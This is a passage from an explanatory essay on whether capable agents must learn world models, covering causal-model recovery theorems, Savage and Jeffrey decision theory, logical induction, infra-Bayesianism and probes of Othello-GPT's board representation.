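If the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention, the observer recovers an approximate network, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. A doctor in model A who always comes within 0.1 of the best expected utility might switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Any estimate in that range still rules out model B. But if the marker had only a weak influence, with 52% of patients ill when it is raised and 48% when it is lowered, a doctor who took both figures to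 be 50% would lose at most 0.04 in expected utility, so the observer might miss the arrow.

They also prove a converse, that anyone with the causal network can compute the best policy after any such intervention and for any utility that depends on the network's variables. An approximate network gives policies with small regret.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables. They measured how often the procedure got the causal arrows wrong, and how far its probabilities were from the true ones, at different levels of regret. The experiment tests whether an observer can extract a small causal network from imperfect decisions, so it provides little evidence about what large trained systems learn.

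According to the paper, a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, and the paper presents this result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem. Like the recovery theorem for goals, though, the proof shows only that an observer can recover the model from the agent's behaviour. A doctor who had memorised the right switch point for every ward would pass all the observer's tests.

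### How much the premises demand

The agent must do well after interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, including ones it can't see, a standard no human doctor meets. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have less causal knowledge, but still some. For example, diet might affect the marker. A doctor who only visits wards where someone has fixed the marker would still need to know how the marker affects illness, but wouldn't need to know anything about diet. The theorem also doesn't cover changes that aren't naturally interventions, such as a hospital starting to admit only certain kinds of patients.

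One could object that an agent that responds well to every intervention has already answered the causal questions. Later work by two of the same researchers lends this some support. Richens and colleagues warn, when discussing experiments that alter a neural network's activations, that assuming good performance under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". The theorem still adds something to its premise, because an observer can recover a whole causal network from an agent that only ever makes one decision. But it is better evidence about what robustness consists of than about whether any actual agent is robust.

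The doctor also knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because coping with an unknown change is harder and so requires at least the same knowledge. Their argument holds if the agent has to do well at once. But a doctor with time to experiment on the new ward could start without a causal model, like the vacuum that explores a house before it plans. Even unlabelled data can help. If everyone on a ward has caught the illness, 80% of the markers will be high under model B but only 50% under model A, so the doctor could tell which model is right by looking at the markers.

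*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that handles unknown changes in its environment by keeping a joint belief about the environment's state and which change has occurred. An agent in the tiger problem can similarly treat the unknown accuracy of its hearing as another hidden feature. The paper proves that the best achievable value is still convex in this joint belief. Because the designer supplies the agent's causal model, the framework shows how such a model helps, but not that every agent needs one.

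Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that the utility depends on. This holds for the doctor, whose decision is scored on whether it matches an illness that is already there, but not for a robot that moves objects or for most agents in POMDPs. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the result without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They apply it to POMDPs and to environments with several agents, where one robust agent can be enough to recover the full causal model and work out good policies for the others.

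Their algorithm, set out in a shorter paper, requires the observer to know the utility function, have access to optimal policies, and already know which variables the decision affects directly. It doesn't recover the probabilities of those variables. If the doctor gave a drug that altered the marker, the algorithm could recover how the marker affects the illness but not how the drug affects the marker.

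Both results also require that no single policy be best under every change. Otherwise, an agent could be perfectly robust by always doing the same thing, like the regulator that opened the cellar vent whatever the weather.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. An exception might be a market where a trader decides whether to hold a share and cares only about the average gain. If the amount of news affects how widely the price swings but not its average, the trader's best decision never depends on the news, and no observer could learn the link between news and price swings from the trader's choices. An environment with randomly chosen probabilities and utilities would never have this property exactly. But many environments come close to it, and an agent that is allowed some regret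 can ignore any variable whose influence on the average is small enough.

### New goals and changed surroundings

The recovery theorem for goals yields a transition model, which an agent can use to plan for any goal in an environment that doesn't change. Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing goals in a fixed environment requires strictly less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment.

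Suppose the state consists of the current patient's X and Y. The agent can keep this patient or admit the next one, whose X and Y are drawn afresh. The transition model contains the four probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the same in models A and B. The agent needs only these to calculate its chances of reaching any goal, such as finding a well patient with a high marker within five admissions. But if everyone in the queue gets the supplement, the probability that the next patient is well with a high marker rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in model A and to 0.5 in model B. An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal before the supplement without knowing how to act after it.

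The transition model fails here because X and Y both take their values within a single step. If a patient's illness tomorrow depended on the marker today, the agent's transition model would already predict what happens when the marker is raised, since it gives the next state from every possible present state. Richens and colleagues note that a transition function carries some causal information, but they leave open exactly how much of it an agent with many goals must have.

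Nayebi proves that a model recovered from an agent's bets gives approximately the right probabilities for the results of the agent's own actions, P(next state | state, do(action)), if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. If choosing doesn't exactly match intervening, the error grows by at most the size of the mismatch.

The condition can fail badly when an agent learns from records of other agents' choices. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, give an example about aspirin. Severe headaches last longer and lead people to take more aspirin. In their simulation, people who take twice the dose have headaches about 1.5 times as long, but giving everyone twice the dose would halve the average duration. If the records leave out severity, an agent that uses them as a transition model will conclude that aspirin prolongs headaches. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in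 *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, therefore start from models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and ask what would justify treating actions as interventions.

Even an exact model of what every action does leaves counterfactual questions open. Nayebi proves this with two models of a single step, in which A is the action, S′ the next state and U a fair coin toss:

Model I: S′ = U

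Model II: S′ = A ⊕ U

Let A = 1 mean that a patient gets a drug and S′ = 1 that the patient recovers. In both models, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. Now take a patient who recovered without the drug, so U = 1. With the drug, this patient would still have recovered in model I but not in model II. The drug has no effect in model I, while in model II it cures half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering.

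If U is drawn afresh each time, no future observation depends on which model is true. Both models give every policy the same chance of success, so no theorem that starts from an agent's success at tasks could show that the agent has the right one. The question can become testable if U is a lasting trait, because the same patient could be given the drug in a later illness. But then U is part of the environment's hidden state, and the agent can predict the drug's effect by keeping a belief about U, as it would for any other hidden state. Nayebi notes another exception. If the environment is deterministic, the transition model is the function from states and actions to next states, so it determines the result of every action in every state.

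This limits one use that Richens and Everitt hope to make of causal models recovered from capable agents, which is to support formal definitions of harm, intent and deception. If harm is defined by comparing what happened to a patient with what would have happened to that patient otherwise, withholding the drug harms some patients in model II and none in model I. But the causal network that their theorem recovers contains the same probabilities in both cases.

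### Could ordinary probability do the same work?

Some philosophers and statisticians deny that interventions need a level of their own. Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and two colleagues defend this view in *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation*, a 2026 manuscript that Nayebi describes as reducing interventional reasoning to probabilistic reasoning over a richer set of variables. In the abstract of a talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) challenges the claim that Bareinboim and colleagues proved causal statements irreducible to probabilistic ones, and promises a general reduction for structural causal models and a theorem in the style of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that anyone who considers the order of a series of coin tosses irrelevant will bet as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. A causal counterpart would show when someone with only ordinary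 probabilities reasons as if there were a causal structure.

The hospital is a simple illustration of how such a reduction can work. Add a variable R that is 0 on the ordinary ward and 1 where everyone has taken the supplement. The disputed quantity is then P(Y = 1 | R = 1), an ordinary conditional probability with no do-operator, which is 0.8 in model A and 0.5 in model B. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) translates a formal language in this general way, by assigning probabilities to complete descriptions of what every relevant intervention would bring about.

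Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for a similar position, using one probability distribution that covers both the observed world and the world after the intervention. In the aspirin example, they assume that headache severity has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does headache duration for a given severity and dose. Only the rule that sets the dose differs. The correct effect of aspirin then follows from ordinary probability theory. They attribute much of the dispute to people using "statistical" only for associations among observed variables.

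A defender of causal models can accept all of this and still ask where the assumptions came from. Records from the ordinary ward, where R is always 0, don't determine P(Y = 1 | R = 1). Someone has to assume that the supplement leaves the process behind the illness unchanged, and say what that process is, which looks like making a causal assumption. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that such problems need "significant modelling assumptions". They also warn that graphs that fit the observations equally well, such as X → Y and Y → X, are no longer interchangeable when used to work out the results of interventions.

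The defender's other reply is that a causal model can be much smaller than a list of the distributions for every intervention. With 20 binary variables, an intervention can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which makes about 3.5 billion combinations. If R had a separate value for each, an agent could never learn all the distributions one by one. A causal network in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160 probabilities to generate them all. This works because an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the rest as they were. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose, which wets the ground when turned on but doesn't alter the way rain wets it.

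Advocates of the reduction can express the same economy as a set of independence assumptions about R. Richens and Everitt's own diagrams mark a change in the environment with an extra node like R, and *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) calls a causal Bayesian network "a concise mathematical model of several distributions indexed by interventions". So the reduction may well succeed as an account of what causal statements mean, but the doctor still has to know just as much. On either view, an agent that has learned only how X and Y are associated on the ordinary ward lacks the information to act well on the new one.

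### Which tasks need which level

A predictive model becomes a causal one, at the level of intervention, as its list of candidate actions grows to include everything that could be done to the environment from outside. If the doctor can hand out the supplement, an accurate transition model already includes the effect of doing so. A causal model goes beyond a transition model when other people or accidents can change things the agent has never changed itself.

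| Task | Knowledge that is enough | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Predict Y from X while nothing changes | How often X and Y occur together | Whether X causes Y |
| Pursue goals in an unchanged environment | The effects of the agent's own actions | Causal relations within a single step |
| Do well at once after a known outside change | The effects of that change on whatever matters to the utility | Causes that neither the change nor the utility involves |
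| Do well eventually after a change | A way of learning from new data | The causal structure, at the start |
| Say what would have happened in a particular case | A structural causal model | Nothing that bears on the case |

One agent can face several of these tasks. The robot vacuum can keep using the kitchen light to predict crumbs as long as only cooks touch the switch. If visitors sometimes turn it on, the vacuum could still learn from experience that the light predicts crumbs less reliably. It needs the causal arrow from cooking to the light only if it must predict correctly on the first evening that someone tells it a visitor is in the house.

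## Reasoners whose beliefs do not describe complete worlds

In the examples of the doctor and the vacuum, someone else has already divided the environment into variables and states. Nearly every theorem so far starts from such a division, and most also place the agent outside the environment. Real agents are not given a list of states, and they are part of the world they reason about. Some decision theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) have therefore worked out what beliefs could look like if they did not describe complete worlds.

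### Savage's states

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of decisions based on states of the world, consequences, acts, and an agent's preferences among the acts. The states exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone who could live on a boat or stay in their home town. Living on the boat means a life without storm damage if the boat is seaworthy and a life with storm damage if it isn't. Staying means life as usual in both states.

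Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine a probability P for the states and a utility u for the consequences. She then prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility:

Σₛ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σₛ P(s) u(g(s))

(The postulates require infinitely many states, so strictly the sums are integrals.) An observer can find the probabilities by offering her a choice between bets on the boat and lottery tickets, as in Nayebi's method.

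This shows that an observer can describe her preferences with probabilities and utilities, not that she has either in her head. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational agents act "as if" they maximise expected utility and need not do so explicitly. The postulates also place no condition on where her preferences came from, so the theorem assigns her the same probabilities whether she studied hulls for years or copied her sister.

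Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences even fit descriptions without probabilities. For example, one could square probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to get degrees of belief of 0.49 and 0.09, and have the agent weight each utility by the square root of the corresponding degree of belief. The degrees of belief don't add up to 1, but every choice stays the same. Elliott asks in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* when such alternatives are different psychological models and when they are different notations for one model. Squaring the probabilities seems to change only the notation. But a researcher still can't determine from preferences alone which numbers to look for inside the agent, or whether to expect numbers at all.

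The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is that the agent really has the corresponding beliefs and desires. This reply has some force because Savage's agent must have a preference between any two acts. With just 20 states and 4 consequences, there are about 1.1 trillion acts, too many for anyone to store a ranking of them one by one.

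But the same requirement makes it doubtful that anyone has such preferences. The acts include every function from states to consequences, even one that brings storm damage only if the boat is seaworthy. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that Savage's framework forces agents to rank clearly impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, reduce this burden by getting essentially the same result with only two constant acts, each of which has the same consequence in every state. Their theory still requires a set of states, though, which the theorist supplies.

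### Jeffrey's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which states, acts and consequences are all propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms for it. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

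Suppose the woman with the boat thinks that, if she lives on it, storm damage has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 0, while no damage has a probability of 0.8 and a desirability of 10. Living on the boat then has a desirability of 8. She has never thought about neighbours. If she later divides "no damage" into a case with noisy neighbours (probability 0.2) and one with quiet neighbours (0.6), she could value them at 7 and 11, because their average, weighted by probability, is 10. If she values them at 7 and 9, she has to revise at least one of her judgments. To be coherent, her new judgments must fit the old ones, but she never has to reach a description that settles every question. Bolker's axioms imply that she can't, since they allow her to divide any possible proposition further.

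Preferences in this theory usually reveal less about probabilities than preferences among Savage's acts do. Suppose a farmer welcomes rain, dreads drought, and is indifferent to learning a tautology. One observer may attribute to the farmer a probability of 0.5 for rain, with desirabilities of 1 for rain and −1 for drought. Another may attribute a probability of 0.75 for rain, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. In both cases the probability-weighted average desirability is 0, which matches the farmer's indifference to the tautology. If the second observer adjusts all the farmer's other probabilities and desirabilities by the same formula, every preference stays the same.

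*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue against a view Demski calls reductive utility. On that view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a computable function assigns each configuration a utility. Demski's counterexample is an agent whose utility is 10 if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility for every possible history, because if the button is never pushed, the program would have to keep searching forever for a later push.

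However, the agent doesn't have to evaluate whole histories. It needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.4 for a push on the first day, 0.2 for the second, 0.1 for the third and so on, which leaves 0.2 for never. Its expected utility is 6. If it doesn't push, this falls to 3.3 after one day, 0 after two and −3.3 after three, and each step is simple arithmetic. (Such an agent would push the button at once, as Demski notes.)

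In a critical review published with the post, a reviewer objects that these probabilities are unusually easy to compute. If someone instead picked a computer program at random, and the button got pushed on day n if the program halted after n steps, anyone could simulate the arrangement, but no algorithm could compute the probability that the button ever gets pushed. The reviewer also objects that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms propositions, or how observations should change their desirability. Under the theory, then, an agent can have coherent beliefs that don't describe complete worlds, but the theory doesn't explain how the agent could compute them. Demski looks to logical induction for that explanation.

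### Prices on sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and no statement can be less probable than one that implies it. A coherent agent would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace coherence with a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

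The reasoner fills in a large table, with a row for each sentence of a formal language and a column for each day. Each entry is a price from 0 to 1. A price of 0.3 means the reasoner will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each column has only finitely many entries above zero, so the reasoner can write it down in full. As the reasoner fills in the table, a theorem prover slowly outputs proofs.

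Imaginary traders test the prices. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until a proof appears, the trader is down another 50 cents each day. After that, every share pays a dollar, and the trader's profit grows without limit. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not, where "possible" means consistent with simple logic and the proofs published so far. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a fast strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm combines the orders of more and more traders and searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain by buying or selling.

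For example, this standard constrains the prices of sentences claiming that certain digits of π are 7s, even when the digits are too far along for anyone to calculate in time. If the reasoner kept pricing these sentences at 0.15, a trader could sell a share in each. The trader would collect 15 cents a share and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. If the price stayed at 0.05, the trader could profit by buying instead. The prices must therefore approach 0.1, assuming that no fast method predicts the digits. For each digit, the prices of the ten possible values must also approach a total of 1, or a trader could profit by buying or selling all ten.

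The reasoner therefore forms sensible beliefs about π without a list of environment states or a rule for how one state leads to another. The price of 0.1 reflects how often similar sentences have turned out to be true. One could fairly describe the theorem prover as the reasoner's environment and the prices as predictions of what the prover will publish. But the reasoner needs no account of how the prover works, and since it takes no actions that affect the prover, it has no predictive world model in the usual sense.

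*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, explains that each sentence's price converges to a limit, and that these limits define a probability distribution over all complete and consistent extensions of the theory. But no algorithm can compute such a distribution if the theory includes ordinary arithmetic. An observer can describe the reasoner as approaching beliefs about complete worlds, but the reasoner does not have such beliefs on any day.

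The guarantees also do little to constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and doesn't select what to reason about. Demski adds that if delay had some benefit, an agent based on logical induction might put off pushing the button forever while remaining fairly confident that it would push it one day.

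### An agent inside its world

An agent in the physical world has to leave out details of that world as well as mathematical facts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. A fully detailed model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy, so part of the model would be as big as all of her, and the model could not fit inside her head.

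A robot vacuum illustrates the size limit. If it has 1,000 bits of memory and the full state of the house, including the vacuum, takes 10,000 bits to describe, each memory state has to stand for 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ states of the house on average.

A second obstacle is that a model can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. The map cannot be accurate, however large the paper. An agent likewise cannot correctly predict its own action if it will see the prediction and do the opposite.

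These arguments still allow an agent to represent itself and its world in some ways. A program can contain its own source code, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, though it couldn't work out most of the consequences. The arguments also allow coarse models. A robot vacuum can easily hold a transition model of 20 rooms, and the recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues would apply to the vacuum if the rooms behaved like a Markov decision process.

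That condition may fail when other agents can predict the vacuum or Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard who learns about her options by occasionally taking one at random. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpredicted and do her no harm, but if stealing were her policy, the interviewer would see it and turn her down. The result of stealing depends on her whole policy, not only on the current state and action, so the transition model has no single correct entry for "steal" that an algorithm could recover.

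Demski and Garrabrant's main worry is about learning. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, and for Emmy none of them can be. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, this settles at one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But suppose the coin shows one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 0.67, and eight tails follow. After those it gives tails 0.65, and 16 heads follow. The agent keeps favouring the wrong side after each switch, and for longer each time.

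A commenter on the same post points out that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to simulate it. The commenter's example is a machine that takes any network of n points and reports either the size of the largest group in which every two points are connected or the size of the largest group in which no two are. The agent doesn't know which, and both sizes are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if the agent submits a network in which every point is connected to every other, the answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replied that such examples are contrived. Still, the example shows that identifying a true hypothesis can be easier than using it, since the agent would know what the machine calculates but be unable to predict most of its answers.

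### Hypotheses with gaps

If no complete hypothesis is true, an agent could use incomplete ones. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of such agents called infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy explains in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In her example, the world is an endless sequence of bits. An incomplete hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with the odd-numbered bits left open.

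No single probability distribution can express this, because a distribution must assign a probability to every pattern of odd bits. Kosoy represents the hypothesis as the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a *credal set*, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The set must be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Instead of a Bayesian agent's prior over distributions, Kosoy's agent has a prior over these sets. If the real sequence fits one of the sets, the agent can learn this and use it, even if the odd bits come from a process too complicated for it to compute.

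Averaging over the set would defeat its purpose. If the average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, the agent will give odds of about a million to one against the next 20 odd bits all being 1, although nothing in the hypothesis supports those odds. Kosoy describes ordinary Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can only use distributions they can compute.

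The agent scores each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest score. Suppose tickets that pay $1 for a correct guess of the next bit cost 40 cents. Before an even bit, the agent buys a ticket on 0. Before an odd bit, it buys nothing, because either ticket loses 40 cents in the worst case. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that people sometimes behave similarly. Many would rather bet on an urn in which they know that half the balls are red than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. An interval of probabilities can explain this preference, but a single probability can't.

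*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a game in which refusing to bet is better than always betting. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one of them, and the player can either guess, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or refuse to bet. Omega knows both answers and foresees the player's guesses, so it asks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one. A player who always bets wins only when both guesses would be right, which happens a quarter of the time, and so loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

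Bob, a Bayesian, bets anyway. Whatever probability he gives "yes" after hearing the question, he considers one of the two answers at least 50% likely, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by guessing it. He could justify refusing only by believing that the true answer depends on his guess. Ingrid uses a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any guess loses money in the worst case, so she refuses.

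But Ingrid's caution can cost her money. If an honest friend asked the questions at random, she would still refuse and miss an average gain of 5 cents a round. She would do better only if one of her hypotheses described honest questioners and she had the chance to learn that it was true. An agent whose hypotheses specify nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so the quality of its decisions depends on what its hypotheses specify.

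A hypothesis can also leave the outcomes of some actions unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class in which each hypothesis assigns one recommended action to each state, restricts the outcomes of that action, and allows any outcome after other actions. This is an extreme version of the partial transition models that Khetarpal and colleagues built from affordances.

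### Many small models

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, and David Lorell have suggested another way for a small mind to cope with a large world. They picture its world model as a moderately sized program made up of many small causal models that call one another when needed.

The savings come partly from causal structure, since a causal network can need far fewer probabilities than a table of every complete state. Reuse saves even more, since a mind could use one small model of how a lamp works for every lamp in a city. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a program that computes factorials by calling itself, which describes an endless causal diagram in a few lines.

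Such a mind also does very little work at a time. When it sees a bird fly past the window, it updates a few nearby variables without considering unrelated ones, such as the price of petrol. When it chooses between two lunches, it calculates only the difference the choice would make, not the total value of everything it cares about. That difference soon shrinks to nothing as its effects are traced through the model.

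Many of the variables in these models are hidden variables that explain how observations are related. For example, the idea of a tree explains why things with bark also tend to have roots. But two minds can make the same predictions without sharing hidden variables. One might explain a series of dice rolls by an unknown bias in the die, while the other might expect the rolls to be correlated in a complicated way. Hidden variables may also correspond to nothing real. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent that believes it lives in a simple computer simulation, but whose inputs come from a light sensor in an office.

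This picture describes how a mind might work, but it doesn't prove that capable agents must work this way, and Wentworth and Lorell say that nobody knows exactly how the updates would run in a large model. Limited memory would favour this kind of design, however. The design also shows that an agent can have a model of complete worlds without thinking about them. The program determines a probability for every combination of its variables, although the mind calculates hardly any of these probabilities.

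### What coherence demands

An agent can be coherent without having a probability for everything. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to a train strike, and has never considered the chance of both. Her beliefs are coherent because at least one complete distribution agrees with them. Many distributions do, and the probability of both ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 across them. The set of these distributions is called a credal set.

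If Ana also gave a probability of 0.1 to both happening, no complete distribution would fit her probabilities. Someone could sell her $1 bets on rain and on a strike for 60 cents each, and buy a $1 bet on both from her for 10 cents. She would pay a net $1.10 and get back at most $1.

So coherence requires only that some complete distribution fits the agent's beliefs. The agent need not store that distribution. An observer can attribute it to the agent, much as Virgo and colleagues' observer could attribute consistent beliefs to a thermostat. With many related propositions, even checking that such a distribution exists can be too hard. Logical induction therefore requires protection only against traders who compute quickly, and Wentworth and Lorell expect a real mind to store some conclusions that contradict one another until it notices the conflict and thinks it through.

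An agent with imprecise beliefs may abandon a plan it previously considered best if it updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. She and Appel avoid this by using a more general kind of belief. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the version for finite problems, where each element of the set has a number added to its expected reward. This number lets the agent keep track of what its plan would have earned if events had gone differently.

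Partial beliefs can be either a partial world model or an alternative to one, depending on what they are about. Wentworth and Lorell's program is a full causal model in compressed form. The woman with the boat has a partial predictive model, because her beliefs cover what living on the boat might lead to. An agent that knows only the even bits also has one. A price of 0.1 on a digit of π is an alternative to a world model, because it guides bets without representing any environment the bettor could act on.

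An observer could detect a gap like Kosoy's by offering the agent Nayebi's lottery tickets. Before an even bit, the agent would rather bet on 0 than take any ticket, even one with a 95% chance of winning. Before an odd bit, it would rather take a ticket with a 5% chance than bet on either 0 or 1. The usual calculation would give each outcome an estimated probability of zero, which is impossible because one of them has to happen. Nayebi's theorem doesn't cover this agent, because passing up a fair bet for a 5% ticket means high regret. But an observer who allowed for credal sets could conclude that the agent has a model of the even bits and none of the odd ones.

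## What has been found inside trained networks

Theorems about an agent's choices show what information those choices contain, but not whether or where the agent stores it. Researchers can look inside a trained neural network. They first have to decide what to look for, because a network can represent the present state without having a transition model, and can predict well without a coherent map of its world.

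### A board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and each of its eight layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each move. The network received only the moves, written as square names such as A4 and H6, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made errors only 0.02%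 of the time, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues trained probes to test whether the activations encoded the state of the board. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a table of weights and classifies each square as black, white or empty. It misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a probe on an untrained network. A more complex probe, a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

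Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player who moves next or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, and a linear probe can't undo this switch. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. So when a probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form the researchers didn't think to look for.

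A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by altering the activations partway through the computation until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then letting the network finish. If the network relies on this information, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results just by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

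The network therefore represents the board and uses it, but much of its play rests on many local rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each neuron by a decision tree with at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They also describe a neuron, found in earlier work, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is only approximate, because whether discs change colour also depends on their current colours and on what is on D4.

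Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that matched one particular way for a move to be legal, such as along a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, the predicted probability of the move fell below a tenth of its former value in 34% of the positions where the move was legal in that way, and in 8% of those where it was legal in another way. The neurons matter, but in most cases the network could find the move in some other way. Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a rough rule may be enough.

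Othello-GPT thus represents the current state of the board, but its information about how moves change that state is spread over many neurons. There is probably no single entry that someone could edit to make it play a variant in which diagonal lines never flip. Other networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and could match their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples.

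### When a readable state counts as a model

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a definition of a world model that builds on this kind of experiment. It requires that a simple function can read a description of the world off the activations, and it adds several other conditions. Kenneth Li is the first author of both papers.

A model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same description off the input. In Othello, a square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, except for the four central squares, which start with discs on them. A linear function of the input can therefore identify the empty squares, so finding that information in the activations is not evidence of a learned model. Such a function can't determine the discs' colours, because they depend on every flip since the discs were placed.

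Data often contain more information than one might expect. Researchers have found a linear map of world geography in a language model's activations. Li and colleagues want more evidence before anyone concludes that the model learned this map, because counts of how often words occur near each other already give a rough linear map of some facts about the world, such as which capital belongs to which country. The mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that, for most systems governed by n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the full state.

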